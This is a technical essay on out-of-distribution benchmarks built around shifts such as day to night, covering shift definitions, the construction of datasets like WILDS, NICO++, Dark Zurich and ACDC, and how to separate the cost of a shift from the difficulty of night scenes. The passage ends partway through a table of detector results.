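# Out-of-distribution benchmarks built on shifts such as day to night, and what they show about reliability

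## What a distribution shift is, and two meanings of "semantic shift"

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers train a machine-learning model on and the data they test or use it on. Models usually do worse after such a shift, sometimes much worse, and researchers build out-of-distribution benchmarks to measure the drop. Each benchmark specifies training examples, test examples that differ from them in some way, and a score. People can often name the difference, such as day versus night in photographs, one hospital versus another in tissue slides, or photographs versus sketches.

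Suppose a carmaker trains a program to recognise cars in daytime photographs, then uses it at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) also uses this example. Each photograph x has a right answer y, "car" or "no car". The training distribution, P_train(x, y), gives the probability of each pair of photograph and answer in the source of the training set. The test distribution, P_test(x, y), does the same for the photographs used to test the program. The test data are in-distribution (ID) if the two distributions are equal and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ. The program's ID accuracy is the share of new daytime photographs it gets right, and its OOD accuracy is the share of night photographs it gets right. To make such scores comparable, a benchmark comes with a split, a fixed division of the dataset into training, validation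 and test parts.

Day and night are two domains, meaning groups of examples that share a source or condition. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, assigns a domain to every example and treats each dataset as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution and share of the examples. A shift is a change in those shares. Suppose the recogniser is tested only on night photographs. If the training set has none, the recogniser faces a domain it was not trained on. If 3% of the training photographs show night streets, a condition that was rare in training is the only one in the test, which Koh and colleagues call a subpopulation shift. They acknowledge that the border between the two cases is blurry, since a domain can appear in training very rarely.

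### Three ways for the data to change

The joint distribution is a product, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x). P(x) is how often each kind of photograph occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the photograph. The usual name for a shift depends on which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the distribution of labels given an input, P(y|x), stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). For example, streets look darker after sunset, but the correct label for a photograph of a car is still "car". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a survey for safety engineers, uses the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

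Label shift is easier to see when the joint distribution is factored the other way, as P(x, y) = P(y)P(x|y). The class frequencies, P(y), change, but the appearance of each class, P(x|y), does not. For example, if a vehicle recogniser is moved from city streets to a motorway at the same time of day, lorries make up more of the traffic, but each lorry looks much the same.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). For example, if annotators labelled pickup trucks as cars last year and new rules class them as lorries, the same photograph now has a different correct label.

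Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, set out definitions of this sort because researchers were using the same name for different kinds of shift and different names for the same kind. They used "covariate shift" only for problems where the input causes the label, such as fraud detection, where a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. For problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, they instead distinguished a change in P(y) (label shift, which they call "prior probability shift") from a change in P(x|y) (concept shift). Recognising a car in a photograph seems to be the second kind of problem, since the car causes the pixels. Strictly applied, their scheme would therefore classify a shift from day to night as concept shift, because what cars look like has changed, while the share of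 cars may not have. Computer-vision papers still call it covariate shift.

If P(y|x) stays fixed, the best possible rule for recognising cars does too, because that rule picks the most probable answer for each photograph. The harm comes from training, which fitted a rule to photographs that included none taken in the dark. Moreno-Torres and colleagues get this wrong in their worked example of a harmful covariate shift. Two classes follow bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5 in training and on −1.5 and 0.5 in testing, so the best boundary between them moves. But moving one class's curve changes P(y|x), so by their own definition the example is not a covariate shift.

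### "Semantic" as the label, and "semantic" as everything else

Two groups of researchers use "semantic shift" for nearly opposite things. One group works on OOD detection, which means flagging inputs unlike the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide shifts into covariate shift, where the classes stay the same, and semantic shift, where the test data contain classes absent from training. A recogniser should still classify a familiar object that looks different, but it should decline to classify an object from a new class, because any label it could give would be wrong. For Wang and colleagues' car recogniser, a bicycle is a semantic shift and night is a covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term the same way.

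Wang and colleagues make this precise by giving each image a list of attributes. Semantic attributes determine the category (a bird's beak shape might be one), and covariate attributes can vary without changing it. A semantic shift changes the distribution of semantic attributes, and a covariate shift changes the distribution of covariate attributes. This works better than the definition earlier in the same paper, under which a semantic shift changes P(y|x) but not P(x). Yang and colleagues note that a shift in the classes naturally shifts the inputs as well. For example, adding a bicycle class adds pictures of bicycles, which changes P(x).

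The other group tests finished models. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, write for evaluators who have a test set but no access to the training data. They define semantic factors as conditions that meaningfully affect performance on a task but that the task's labels do not encode. They sort these into imaging conditions (sensor, viewpoint, colour or greyscale), scene conditions (weather, illumination, time of day) and content (how crowded the scene is, whether it is rural or urban). For example, a drone detector trained mostly on daytime images may do poorly at night. Hashemi and colleagues call time of day a semantic factor because it is something a person would say about the picture, while Wang and colleagues call it a covariate because they use "semantic" only for what the label says.

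Driving research has also adopted the broader meaning. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) took motion planners (the part of a driving system that chooses the path) trained on North American and Singaporean roads and tested them on 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco. They call this a semantic shift, meaning unfamiliar street layouts, dense crowds of pedestrians and cyclists, and regional driving habits. Other papers define the term differently, so readers have to check the definition in each one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it to any change in P(y|x), which most people would call concept shift, and Hodge and colleagues use it for both label shift and concept shift.

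From here on, "semantic shift" means a change in a semantic factor, such as day to night, unless otherwise noted. A new-class shift introduces classes absent from training. A label-preserving shift changes how the inputs look but not the set of classes or the right answers.

Whether something is a factor or a label depends on the task. Time of day is the label for a program that sorts photographs into day and night. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that snow and beach, which are backgrounds in some datasets, are classes in ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled images. Whether a class is new can also be a matter of opinion. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) consider a classifier that has learned dogs and vehicles and is then given a cat. The cat could be seen as a new class, or as an unfamiliar kind of animal if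 the classifier has in effect learned animals and vehicles.

### Hard cases at night

When a camera at night captures only a car's two red tail lights, the right answer is still "car", so this is not a new-class shift. It is less clear whether P(y|x) has stayed the same, because that depends on what x is. If x is a small crop around the lights, P(y|x) has probably changed, because two red spots in a daytime crop could be reflectors or part of a shop sign, while on a dark road they are most likely a vehicle. If x is the whole frame, one can argue that P(y|x) is constant, but this does not help the learner, because the daytime training set contains no such frames. The available evidence also changes. By day a recogniser can use bodywork, wheels and windows, so it hardly matters whether the lamps are lit, but at night the lamps may be all that is visible. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation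 and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) mentions detectors built for rear lights alone in its review of earlier work on night vision.

A pedestrian whom no annotator can see is a harder case, because there is a correct label but the photograph does not show it. Sakaridis and colleagues faced this problem with Dark Zurich, their dataset of drives through Zurich by day, at twilight and at night. The task is segmentation, in which a program assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. They call regions that a person cannot make out "invalid", and they let annotators consult a daytime photograph of the same place to identify what is there. On an invalid pixel, their scoring accepts either the class that the annotators identified or the answer "invalid", which counts as an error on any other pixel.

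Such pixels are common. In *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019), an earlier version of the work, annotators labelled 272.2 million pixels in 151 night images and marked 56.7 million of them, about a fifth, as invalid. Several labels are plausible for these pixels, and even an excellent model can't be expected to do as well on them as it does by day. Scoring them in the ordinary way penalizes the model for lacking information that the camera never recorded. Annotators who have to guess also make mistakes. The 2019 paper reports severe labelling errors, especially in dark regions, in roughly 70% of the 345 densely annotated night images of BDD100K, a widely used driving dataset, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct prediction.

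For Dark Zurich, drivers repeated the same laps on the same day, from daylight into darkness, and Sakaridis and colleagues used GPS to pair each dark image with its nearest daytime one. The buildings and kerbs stay roughly fixed within a pair, but the traffic changes, and the daytime image is no help with a pedestrian who was there only at night. Their method therefore has to allow for moving objects that differ within a pair. If the night drive has fewer cyclists and more taxis, the label distribution P(y) has also changed, and overall accuracy can change for a reason unrelated to light.

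Real day-to-night data can therefore contain concurrent shifts, in which the inputs, the label frequencies and whether the question can be answered all change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues mentioned cases where P(x) and P(y|x) both change, but said that researchers usually leave them out, partly because they are rarer and partly because they are so hard to solve, which the paper considered impossible at the time. Rarity seems a weak reason to leave them out when studying night driving.

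### Ordinary training, and training for unseen domains

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The true risk of a model f is its expected loss over the whole distribution, R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]. If the loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the probability of a mistake. Nobody has the whole distribution, so ERM looks for the model with the smallest average loss on the n training examples, (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)). That average is a reasonable estimate of the true risk when the examples come from the distribution in which the model will work, but a low average loss on daytime images doesn't guarantee a low risk at night. Domain generalisation methods, which have to beat ERM as a baseline, train on some domains (such as dawn, noon and dusk) and aim for good performance on a domain absent from training. One approach is to look for features that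 work equally well in every training domain. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes that these methods address covariate shift with the classes held the same. Koh and colleagues add that the training and test domains typically have to resemble one another for the problem to be tractable.

### Accuracy under one shift, and reliability

OOD accuracy at night is an average over the night photographs in one test set. That average is not enough to decide whether to put the recogniser in a car. For that decision, reliability means dependable performance across the conditions of use taken together, with usable warning of failure.

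A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and light, in which its makers claim it is safe. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside this domain, such as a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe, from inputs inside it that the model has learned badly, such as a rare European sign with few training images. Night can be either, depending on what the makers claim, and a model trained on daytime images could have the same night accuracy in both cases. If the makers claim the system is safe at night, they need to improve the model's night performance, but if they claim this only until dusk, the system needs to detect dusk.

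An average also hides where errors occur. Koh and colleagues report that a classifier of land use in satellite images reaches 55.3% accuracy on the Americas but 32.8% on Africa, and they judge it by the worse region. The effects of combined shifts are also hard to predict. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) reports closed-loop driving tests, in which the model's actions affect what it sees next. Going from day to night reduced in-distribution performance by 31.00% on average, and going from rural to urban scenes reduced it by 31.15%. Both changes together reduced it by 28.6%, slightly less than either alone, while day to night combined with spring to summer reduced it by 81.0%. Adding up the single-shift results would not have given either figure.

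The kind of failure also matters. Canevaro and colleagues tested planners in unfamiliar cities, and those that imitate human drivers lost up to 76% of their overall score, even though the researchers had loosened several scoring thresholds for those cities. Rule-based planners also lost a lot, but mostly because they made less progress, and they had the fewest collisions.

Yang and colleagues say in their 2021 survey that a trustworthy recognition system should be accurate on known examples and should also detect unknown ones, then reject them or hand them to a person. Sakaridis and colleagues apply this idea of warning to familiar classes in the dark. If the vision system misses a pedestrian but marks that part of the image as invalid, the rest of the driving system may still avoid the accident. Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify how good the warning must be, as a false alarm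 rate at a given detection rate. The false alarm rate matters because a detector that flagged every frame after sunset would catch every failure at night but would be useless in a car sold for night driving.

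## How benchmarks around a chosen shift are built

To build a benchmark for a shift such as day to night, researchers need correctly labeled test images that differ from the training images in the chosen way and, ideally, in no other. Each method of getting them gives up some control or some realism. Researchers can combine image collections of different styles, re-split an existing dataset, film the same route under different conditions, photograph images on a screen under controlled light, or use software to make daytime images look like night.

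### Joining pictures of different styles

PACS, a dataset from 2017, takes its name from its four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. To build a benchmark like this, researchers choose a set of classes, gather pictures of every class in each style, and record the style as the domain. They then train a model on three styles, test it on the fourth, and repeat this until they have tested on every style.

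The classes stay the same, so a horse is labelled "horse" in all four domains, but almost everything else can change. Sketches lack colour and often a background, and people who draw horses may favour different poses from people who photograph them. A drop in performance from photos to sketches therefore can't be attributed to line drawing alone. Koh and colleagues consider such datasets important for systematic study, but say they do not generally reflect the shifts a model is likely to meet in use.

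In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues object to testing on one domain at a time. They argue that a model in real use has to be reliable under whatever conditions come up, and they call single-domain testing a compromise that researchers have to make because their datasets have only four to six domains. Testing this way also makes it hard to see how evenly a model performs across domains. If a PACS experiment gives 95% on photos and 75% on sketches, the scores come from two different models, each trained on a different set of three styles.

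NICO++ has more domains so that researchers can test one trained model on several of them. It covers 80 classes in ten shared domains (grass, water, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark), and each class also has ten domains of its own. Zhang and colleagues ran more than 32,000 searches for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass", downloaded over a million images, and kept the 232,400 or so on which two annotators agreed about class and domain. Their standard test uses the six shared domains that were public at the time. They train on four and test on the other two, and do this three times so that all six are tested.

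In one NICO++ run, Zhang and colleagues trained an ERM model on autumn, rock, outdoor and water images. It reached 82.31% on grass images but only 72.42% on dim ones. Models trained on images from the test domains reached 90.27% and 89.29%, so the ERM model fell about 8 points short on grass and 17 on dim. A test on grass alone would have made it look much more robust. Scores also vary less between training runs on NICO++ than on PACS. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation for ERM was 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.82 on PACS. The smaller variation leaves less to gain from oracle selection.

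Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for what a good benchmark looks like. They measure covariate shift, M_cov, as the largest change between two domains in how much any two models disagree. Their measure of concept shift, M_cpt, is how much the correct labelling rules of the two domains disagree. This can come out differently depending on which domain's images they use, so they take both a minimum and a maximum. For a model h with training error ε_train and test error ε_test, they prove two bounds:

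ε_test(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + M_cov + M_cpt(min)

ε_test(h) ≥ M_cpt(max) − M_cov − ε_train(h)

The second bound means that if the labelling rules differ enough, every model that fits the training data must do badly on the test data. Zhang and colleagues therefore want a large covariate shift and a small concept shift. For PACS, they estimate concept shift, M_cpt(max), at 0.537 and covariate shift, M_cov, at 0.325, so even a model with no training error would have a test error of at least 0.212. For NICO++, the estimates are 0.192 and 0.338, so the bound is below zero and sets no minimum test error.

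The PACS estimate of 0.537 is hard to accept as a measure of concept shift. Nobody has the true labelling rules, so Zhang and colleagues used models trained on each domain instead. A model trained on photos will misname many sketches, and their measure counts these errors as disagreement about the right answer, even though the correct label for a horse is the same in both domains. At least part of the estimate probably comes from the failure to generalise that the benchmark is supposed to test.

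### Re-splitting a dataset that already exists

Re-splitting an existing dataset needs no new images, and the simplest way to do it is by metadata. Koh and colleagues trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, and they split wildlife photographs by the camera that took them. A time-of-day tag is likewise enough to separate day from night in BDD100K. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) note in *ACDC* that about 40% of its object detection images show night scenes.

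Researchers can also compute the property they want to split on. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, describe this with two functions. A characterisation function c turns each example s into a description, c(s), which can be a number or a list of numbers. A splitting function f then assigns the example to the "seen" part, for training and validation, or to the "unseen" part, for testing. Researchers change c to test a different kind of shift and f to hold out a different portion of the data.

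Navarro and colleagues applied this to about 45,000 driving scenarios from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The task is trajectory prediction, in which a model receives a map and the recent movements of vehicles and pedestrians and predicts where they will go. The researchers made three benchmarks, each with about 15% of the scenarios held out:

- *BackgroundAgents* counts the road users that, according to human annotators, do not affect what the self-driving car does. The scenarios with the most of them become the test.
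- *EgoSafeShift* scores how safety-critical each scenario is for the car and holds out the highest scores.
- *Environments* turns each road map into a network, groups networks of similar shape, and holds out the groups that stand furthest apart from the rest.

An ordinary random split served as a control. Across five predictors, the error in the predicted end point averaged 0.57% higher on the unseen part of the random split than on the seen part, compared with 21.08% higher in BackgroundAgents.

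Scenarios with many irrelevant road users probably also have busier junctions and slower traffic, so the test set differs in these ways too. Navarro and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that, because every scenario comes from the same source in the same format, only the induced shift varies. In BackgroundAgents, they also remove the irrelevant road users from the test scenarios but not from the training scenarios. The average collision rate in the predictions fell by 21.94% on the unseen part, perhaps because fewer road users remained to collide with. They trained each model only once per benchmark, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

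A re-split can also change how hard the test examples are, not just how unfamiliar. The held-out scenarios in EgoSafeShift involve several vehicles crossing the car's path, and a model might do worse on them even if it had trained on plenty of similar ones. In Environments, the test scenarios may instead be easier than the training ones, since the illustrated test scenario is a fast, straight road and the illustrated training scenario is a complicated urban one. To measure the effect of the shift, researchers need an ID comparison, a reference score without the shift. The best comparison here would be the score on the same test of a model trained on similar scenarios. Navarro and colleagues instead compare each model with its own results on the random split, which has different test scenarios.

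### Filming the same route twice

If researchers split BDD100K by time of day, the day and night images show different streets. Dark Zurich avoids this by repeating the same laps at different times of day. Sakaridis and colleagues took one frame per second from their training laps, which gave 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images, all without labels. They took another 201 night images from two separate laps, 151 for testing and 50 for validation, and had annotators label them. The training, validation and test laps cover different parts of the city, so a model isn't trained on images of the test streets.

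The camera and the route stay the same between day and night, but the light sources and the traffic change. Headlights, street lamps and lit windows are part of driving at night, while a change such as a van having left its parking space is incidental to the particular drive.

For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues extended the approach to four conditions, with 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night. They filmed in Switzerland, drove each route again in clear daytime weather, and used GPS to match the frames. Each recording contains only one of the four conditions, which keeps them separate but means that ACDC has no images of rain at night, a common and difficult combination.

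The researchers kept only the stretches of ACDC footage where the condition was intense, because they wanted the largest possible shift from normal driving, so a score on the fog images measures performance in thick fog. They also mounted the camera in front of the windscreen for the night and normal drives but behind it for fog, rain and snow. This doesn't affect the comparison between day and night, but a comparison between clear weather and rain also includes the effect of filming through wet glass.

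All 4,006 annotations in the 2021 version of ACDC belong to images of the adverse conditions. The daytime images have no annotations to score predictions against, so researchers can't use the pairs to compare a model's scores on the same scene by day and by night. The normal images help the annotators and help train models that use them as a guide.

### Labelling night images from the daytime view

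Dark Zurich's annotators label each night image in two steps. An annotator first sees only the night image, marks the regions she can identify with certainty, and puts the rest into a mask of invalid pixels. She then consults the corresponding daytime photograph and assigns classes to as much of the night image as she can. If the photograph shows that a black area above the road is a building, she labels it "building" but leaves it in the mask.

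The two photographs don't line up exactly, so annotators draw cautious boundaries in the invalid regions and leave a gap where they aren't sure. Pixels that are still unclear after the second look get no label and don't count in the score. Sakaridis and colleagues report that about a quarter of the labelled pixels across all 201 images are invalid, up from a fifth in the 2019 set. Pairs of annotators independently labelled 20 images and agreed on 93.5% of the class labels and 95% of the mask.

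ACDC's annotators also work in two stages, but in the second they see both the video the image came from and the photograph taken in normal conditions. The video helps them label moving objects, such as a cyclist who is invisible in one frame but may have passed under a street lamp a second earlier. A photograph from another day would not show him. The mask is also slightly different, since it contains every pixel whose label changed between the two stages, including those the annotator first labelled wrongly. Sakaridis and colleagues report an average of 3.3 hours per image, which comes to more than 13,000 hours for the whole dataset.

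The masks matter when researchers score a model. The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For the class "person", it is the number of pixels correctly labelled as person, divided by the number that are person in the prediction, in the true labels or in both. For Dark Zurich, Sakaridis and colleagues extended it to a version that allows "invalid" as an answer:

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

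TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives of ordinary IoU. TI is the number of person pixels in the mask that the model labels invalid, and FI is the number of person pixels that it labels invalid although the annotator could identify them.

Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, of which 40 are too dark for anyone to identify. A model that labels the 60 visible pixels correctly and the rest "building" scores 60/100, or 0.6, for the class "person". If it labels the 40 dark pixels invalid instead, it scores 1.0. If it also wrongly labels 20 of the visible pixels invalid, it scores (40 + 40)/100, or 0.8.

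Existing models don't have an "invalid" class, so the evaluation treats every prediction below a confidence threshold as invalid. With the best threshold, the four models tested gained about 2 to 3 points over their ordinary IoU. The models were therefore generally less confident where people could not see, although nobody had trained them for this.

### Photographing a screen in a dark room

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-ES dataset by photographing existing photographs displayed on a screen. This keeps the scene identical between shots, which is impossible when driving along the same street twice. They used 2,000 images from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals in 200 classes, and showed them one at a time on a large screen in a completely dark room with two ceiling lamps.

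The researchers photographed each image with the lamps on and with the lamps off. In each case they took five shots with automatic exposure, then one shot at each combination of manual settings for the sensor's sensitivity to light (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. They used 64 combinations for the 1,000 validation images and 27 for the 1,000 test images. Including the automatic shots, they took 138,000 validation photographs and 64,000 test photographs, or 202,000 in all. They then cropped each photograph to the displayed picture, and three people checked the results against the originals.

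Objects, poses, backgrounds and labels stay the same, so researchers can compare two camera settings on the same content. The noise and loss of detail are also real, because they occur while the camera is taking the picture. Most earlier tests, such as ImageNet-C, add noise or blur to a finished digital image. Baek and colleagues report that some of the photographs lose essential visual features altogether, so a low score partly reflects unreasonable camera settings.

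In ImageNet-ES, the screen produces its own light, so switching off the lamps does not turn a daytime scene into night. A car photographed in sunlight still looks sunlit, with its headlights off and its shadow on the road. Although the benchmark is good evidence about cameras and exposure, it is therefore weaker evidence about streets after dark.

### Turning day into night by computer

Researchers can edit a labelled daytime photograph to look like night. In principle, they can reuse the labels because the same cars stay in the same places, but editing can change the scene as well as the exposure. Editing also lets researchers produce rare conditions on demand.

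Adding fog to clear images by program has worked for some time. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a program can use each pixel's distance to fade it by the right amount. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers et al., 2026) mentions an early dataset of this kind, Foggy Cityscapes, which helped models segment real foggy scenes. Night is harder to simulate because the program has to darken the image, turn on headlights and street lamps, and work out what they would illuminate.

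Ruck and colleagues at the British company Advai took 40 clear-day images from ACDC and made fog, rain, snow and night versions of each. They used two libraries of hand-written rules and four generative image editors, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba (Qwen) and Black Forest Labs (Flux), and judged the results in two ways.

In the first, three AI models that can interpret images voted on whether each edit looked realistic and left the rest of the scene unchanged. The second used CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar images lie close together. The researchers described the real images of each condition k by their average embedding μ_k and their spread Σ_k, and measured how far an edited image with embedding x lay from them:

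d_k(x) = √((x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k))

They then subtracted the same distance computed to all the adverse-condition images pooled together, to reduce the influence of features shared by every street scene. The table gives the best result for each condition, though the best editor sometimes differed between the two measures.

| Condition | Distance, best edits | Distance, real images | Acceptance, best edits | Acceptance, real images |
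|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 6.3 | 1.6 | 0.925 | 0.917 |
| Rain | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 3.2 | 0.975 | 0.992 |
| Night | 130.3 | 2.0 | 0.958 | 1.000 |

Synthetic night images are about nine times as far from real ones as synthetic fog images, the next worst, yet the AI judges voted them nearly as convincing as real photographs. Ruck and colleagues think the distance measure is at fault, and they have some evidence. Flux often made its night images almost completely black. All three judges rejected such images, which had distances of 92 to 142, but unanimously accepted night images from Google's and Alibaba's editors with distances of 337 to 406. The distance is therefore a poor guide to realism, since it rates nearly black images as closer to real photographs than images the judges found convincing.

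This doesn't show that the judges are right, though. No people rated the images, and the judges disagreed. Google's Gemini accepted 99.4% of the real images but only 43.8% of the edited ones, while the other two accepted over 70% of the edited ones. Gemini may be detecting flaws that the others miss. Neither measure tests whether a car detector makes the same mistakes on edited night images as on real ones, which matters most for a benchmark. One could check this by editing ACDC's daytime images into night scenes and comparing a detector's errors on them with its errors on the matching real night images.

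Reusing the original labels is also a problem because an edit can change the content of a scene. The rule-based libraries rarely did this, but their night images looked false, with acceptance rates of 0.158 and 0.125. The better generative editors had the opposite weakness. When the judges rejected one of OpenAI's edits, changed content was the only complaint in 74.0% of the classified reasons. In one example, Alibaba's editor added convincing fog but also removed a black car and a white van. Scored against the old labels, a detector that correctly reported no van would lose points.

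### Choosing which shifts to keep

Researchers also have to choose which shifts to include in a benchmark, and Koh and colleagues used three criteria for WILDS. First, performance had to drop substantially from ID to OOD data. Second, the split and the scoring had to reflect a real-world situation that experts in the field face. Third, the shift had to offer what they called "potential leverage", meaning that the training data had to come from several domains, with each example's domain recorded, so that a method could learn what changes between domains and what doesn't.

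Candidates without an appreciable drop were left out. An appendix lists five of them:

- police records, used to predict criminal possession of a weapon, across race and location
- the binding of proteins to DNA across cell types
- object recognition in BDD100K across locations (Koh and colleagues tried time of day there too)
- the sentiment of Amazon reviews across product categories and time
- the sentiment of Yelp reviews across users and time.

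Koh and colleagues built WILDS to help people develop better training methods, and they argue that such a benchmark must be "non-trivial but also possible to solve". If ordinary training already does as well on the new domain as on the old one, there is no performance gap for a better method to close.

This is a sensible way to choose test problems for method developers, but the drops in WILDS do not estimate the typical drop under a distribution shift. Suppose that each of the ten datasets in the suite lost 20 points and each of the five in the appendix lost none. The average would be 20 points for the suite but about 13 for all fifteen. Even 13 would not be a reliable estimate, because the fifteen were not a random sample of the shifts that occur in practice. The third criterion also excludes cases where the training data give a method too little to work with and the drop might be very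 large, and the suite alone does not show which of the two exclusions has the larger effect.

ACDC is also a selective sample, because Sakaridis and colleagues favored stretches with intense weather, but this selection is easier to allow for. They chose by the weather itself, so someone who expects only light fog knows that the test is harsher than their own conditions. The first WILDS criterion instead depends on how much accuracy particular models lost. To estimate how much accuracy a car's vision system usually loses at nightfall, researchers would have to choose the roads and hours before seeing any model's score.

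## Experiments that change day to night and little else

Night photographs, like the held-out scenarios in a re-split dataset, can be harder as well as less familiar. Training on night images should remove the unfamiliarity but not the difficulty. The drop from a day score to a night score includes both, so it usually does not measure the effect of the shift alone.

### Separating the shift from the difficulty

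Take a made-up example. A model trained on daytime images scores 90% on new daytime images and 70% on night images. The same kind of model, trained on an equally large set of night images, scores 75% on those same night images. Write S(a, b) for the score of a model trained on a and tested on b. The drop then splits into two parts:

S(day, day) − S(day, night) = [S(day, day) − S(night, night)] + [S(night, night) − S(day, night)]

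20 = 15 + 5

Only 5 of the 20 points are due to the shift. The other 15 are due to night being harder, at least for this kind of model with this much training data. A carmaker that collected night images could expect to gain about 5 points. To gain more, it would need a better camera, brighter headlights or a better model.

Koh and colleagues make the same argument in WILDS about a program that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields, trained in Europe and tested in North America. If the wheat in the test fields grows more densely, its heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on those fields would score lower. They therefore distinguish several ID comparisons by what the reference model is trained and tested on. Three of them matter here:

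- *Train-to-train* tests the day-trained model on new daytime images. In the example this gives 90%, and an apparent cost of 20 points.
- *Test-to-test* trains a second model on night images and tests it on night images. This gives 75%, and a cost of 5 points.
- *Mixed-to-test* trains a second model on day and night images together and tests it on night images. If that model scored 74%, the cost would be 4 points.

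Test-to-test isolates the shift best, but a fair version needs as many labelled training images from the night as from the day. None of the ten WILDS datasets had enough test-domain data for this. Mixed-to-test needs fewer night images, because researchers can swap them in for part of the daytime training set and keep the total the same. It may understate how much the shift hurts performance, since the second model has to learn both conditions and could be slightly worse at night than a model trained only on night images. Train-to-train needs no second model, which is probably why it is so common. Koh and colleagues consider it acceptable when the training and test domains are about equally hard, for example when the test cameras are chosen at random from hundreds of wildlife cameras. Day and night images are not equally hard, so they don't meet this condition.

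An experiment on Amazon reviews in the WILDS appendix shows that the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Koh and colleagues trained a language model to predict star ratings from reviews in four product categories, such as books and electronics. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, which it had not been trained on. The shift lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points in this train-to-train comparison. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on them, so the shift had lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The first comparison missed most of this drop because clothing reviews are easier to rate.

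The gaps reported for the WILDS datasets therefore don't all measure the same thing. The 13.7-point drop on wheat comes from a mixed-to-test comparison. The 22.9-point drop when a tumour classifier moves to a new hospital comes from a train-to-train comparison, so some of it could be due to one hospital's slides being harder to classify.

### A night test with no drop

Koh and colleagues ran a time-of-day test on BDD100K but left it out of WILDS. The model predicted whether each image contained each of nine kinds of object: bicycles, buses, cars, motorcycles, pedestrians, riders, traffic lights, traffic signs and trucks. The score was the average accuracy over the nine predictions. The training set had 64,993 images. The 4,860 validation images had the same mix of day and night as the training set, and none of the 4,742 test images were taken in daytime. Over three training runs, the ERM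 model averaged 87.1% on the validation images and 89.7% on the test images, so its accuracy was 2.6 points higher after the shift.

The model was trained on roughly 30,000 non-daytime images, about half of its training set. The share of such images rose from about half in training to all in testing, which is a mild subpopulation shift. Nobody trained a model on the daytime images alone, so the result is not evidence that a day-trained model performs well at night.

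It is also a train-to-train comparison, and it most likely shows that this task is easier at night. If half of the validation images were taken by day and the other half were as easy as the test images, the model's daytime accuracy would be only about 84.5%.

Koh and colleagues attribute the result to the task, since it is probably harder to draw an accurate box around a car at night than to notice tail lights and conclude that the picture contains a car. That seems right for cars, but label frequencies may matter too. Suppose that bicycles appear in 10% of daytime images and 2% of night images. A model that always answers "no bicycle", without using the image, would be right 90% of the time by day and 98% at night. This effect alone could make average accuracy over nine labels, some of them rare, higher at night.

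Results differ for tasks that require the model to locate things. Koh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found lower scores outside daytime for segmentation and for object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names it. Hashemi and colleagues later tested a detector on BDD100K after training it on equal numbers of day and night images, a mix similar to that in the WILDS experiment. It scored 0.517 on daytime images and 0.411 on night images.

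That score is mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure for detection. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its intersection over union with the annotator's box is at least 0.5. Average precision summarises how many of the detector's boxes for one class are correct, going from its most confident predictions to its least confident, and mAP is the average over all classes. A detector that correctly reports a car but draws the box badly gets credit in the WILDS task but not here.

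### Changing the share of night images in training

*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) varied the mix of day and night images in training while keeping the night test the same. Xu trained a small detector, YOLOv5s, on five sets of 40,000 BDD100K images, replacing 5,000 daytime images with night ones from one set to the next. All five detectors were then tested on night images only. Xu also repeated the experiment with extra training images that a program had converted from day to night.

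| Night images among the 40,000 | mAP at night (%) | mAP at night with converted images added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
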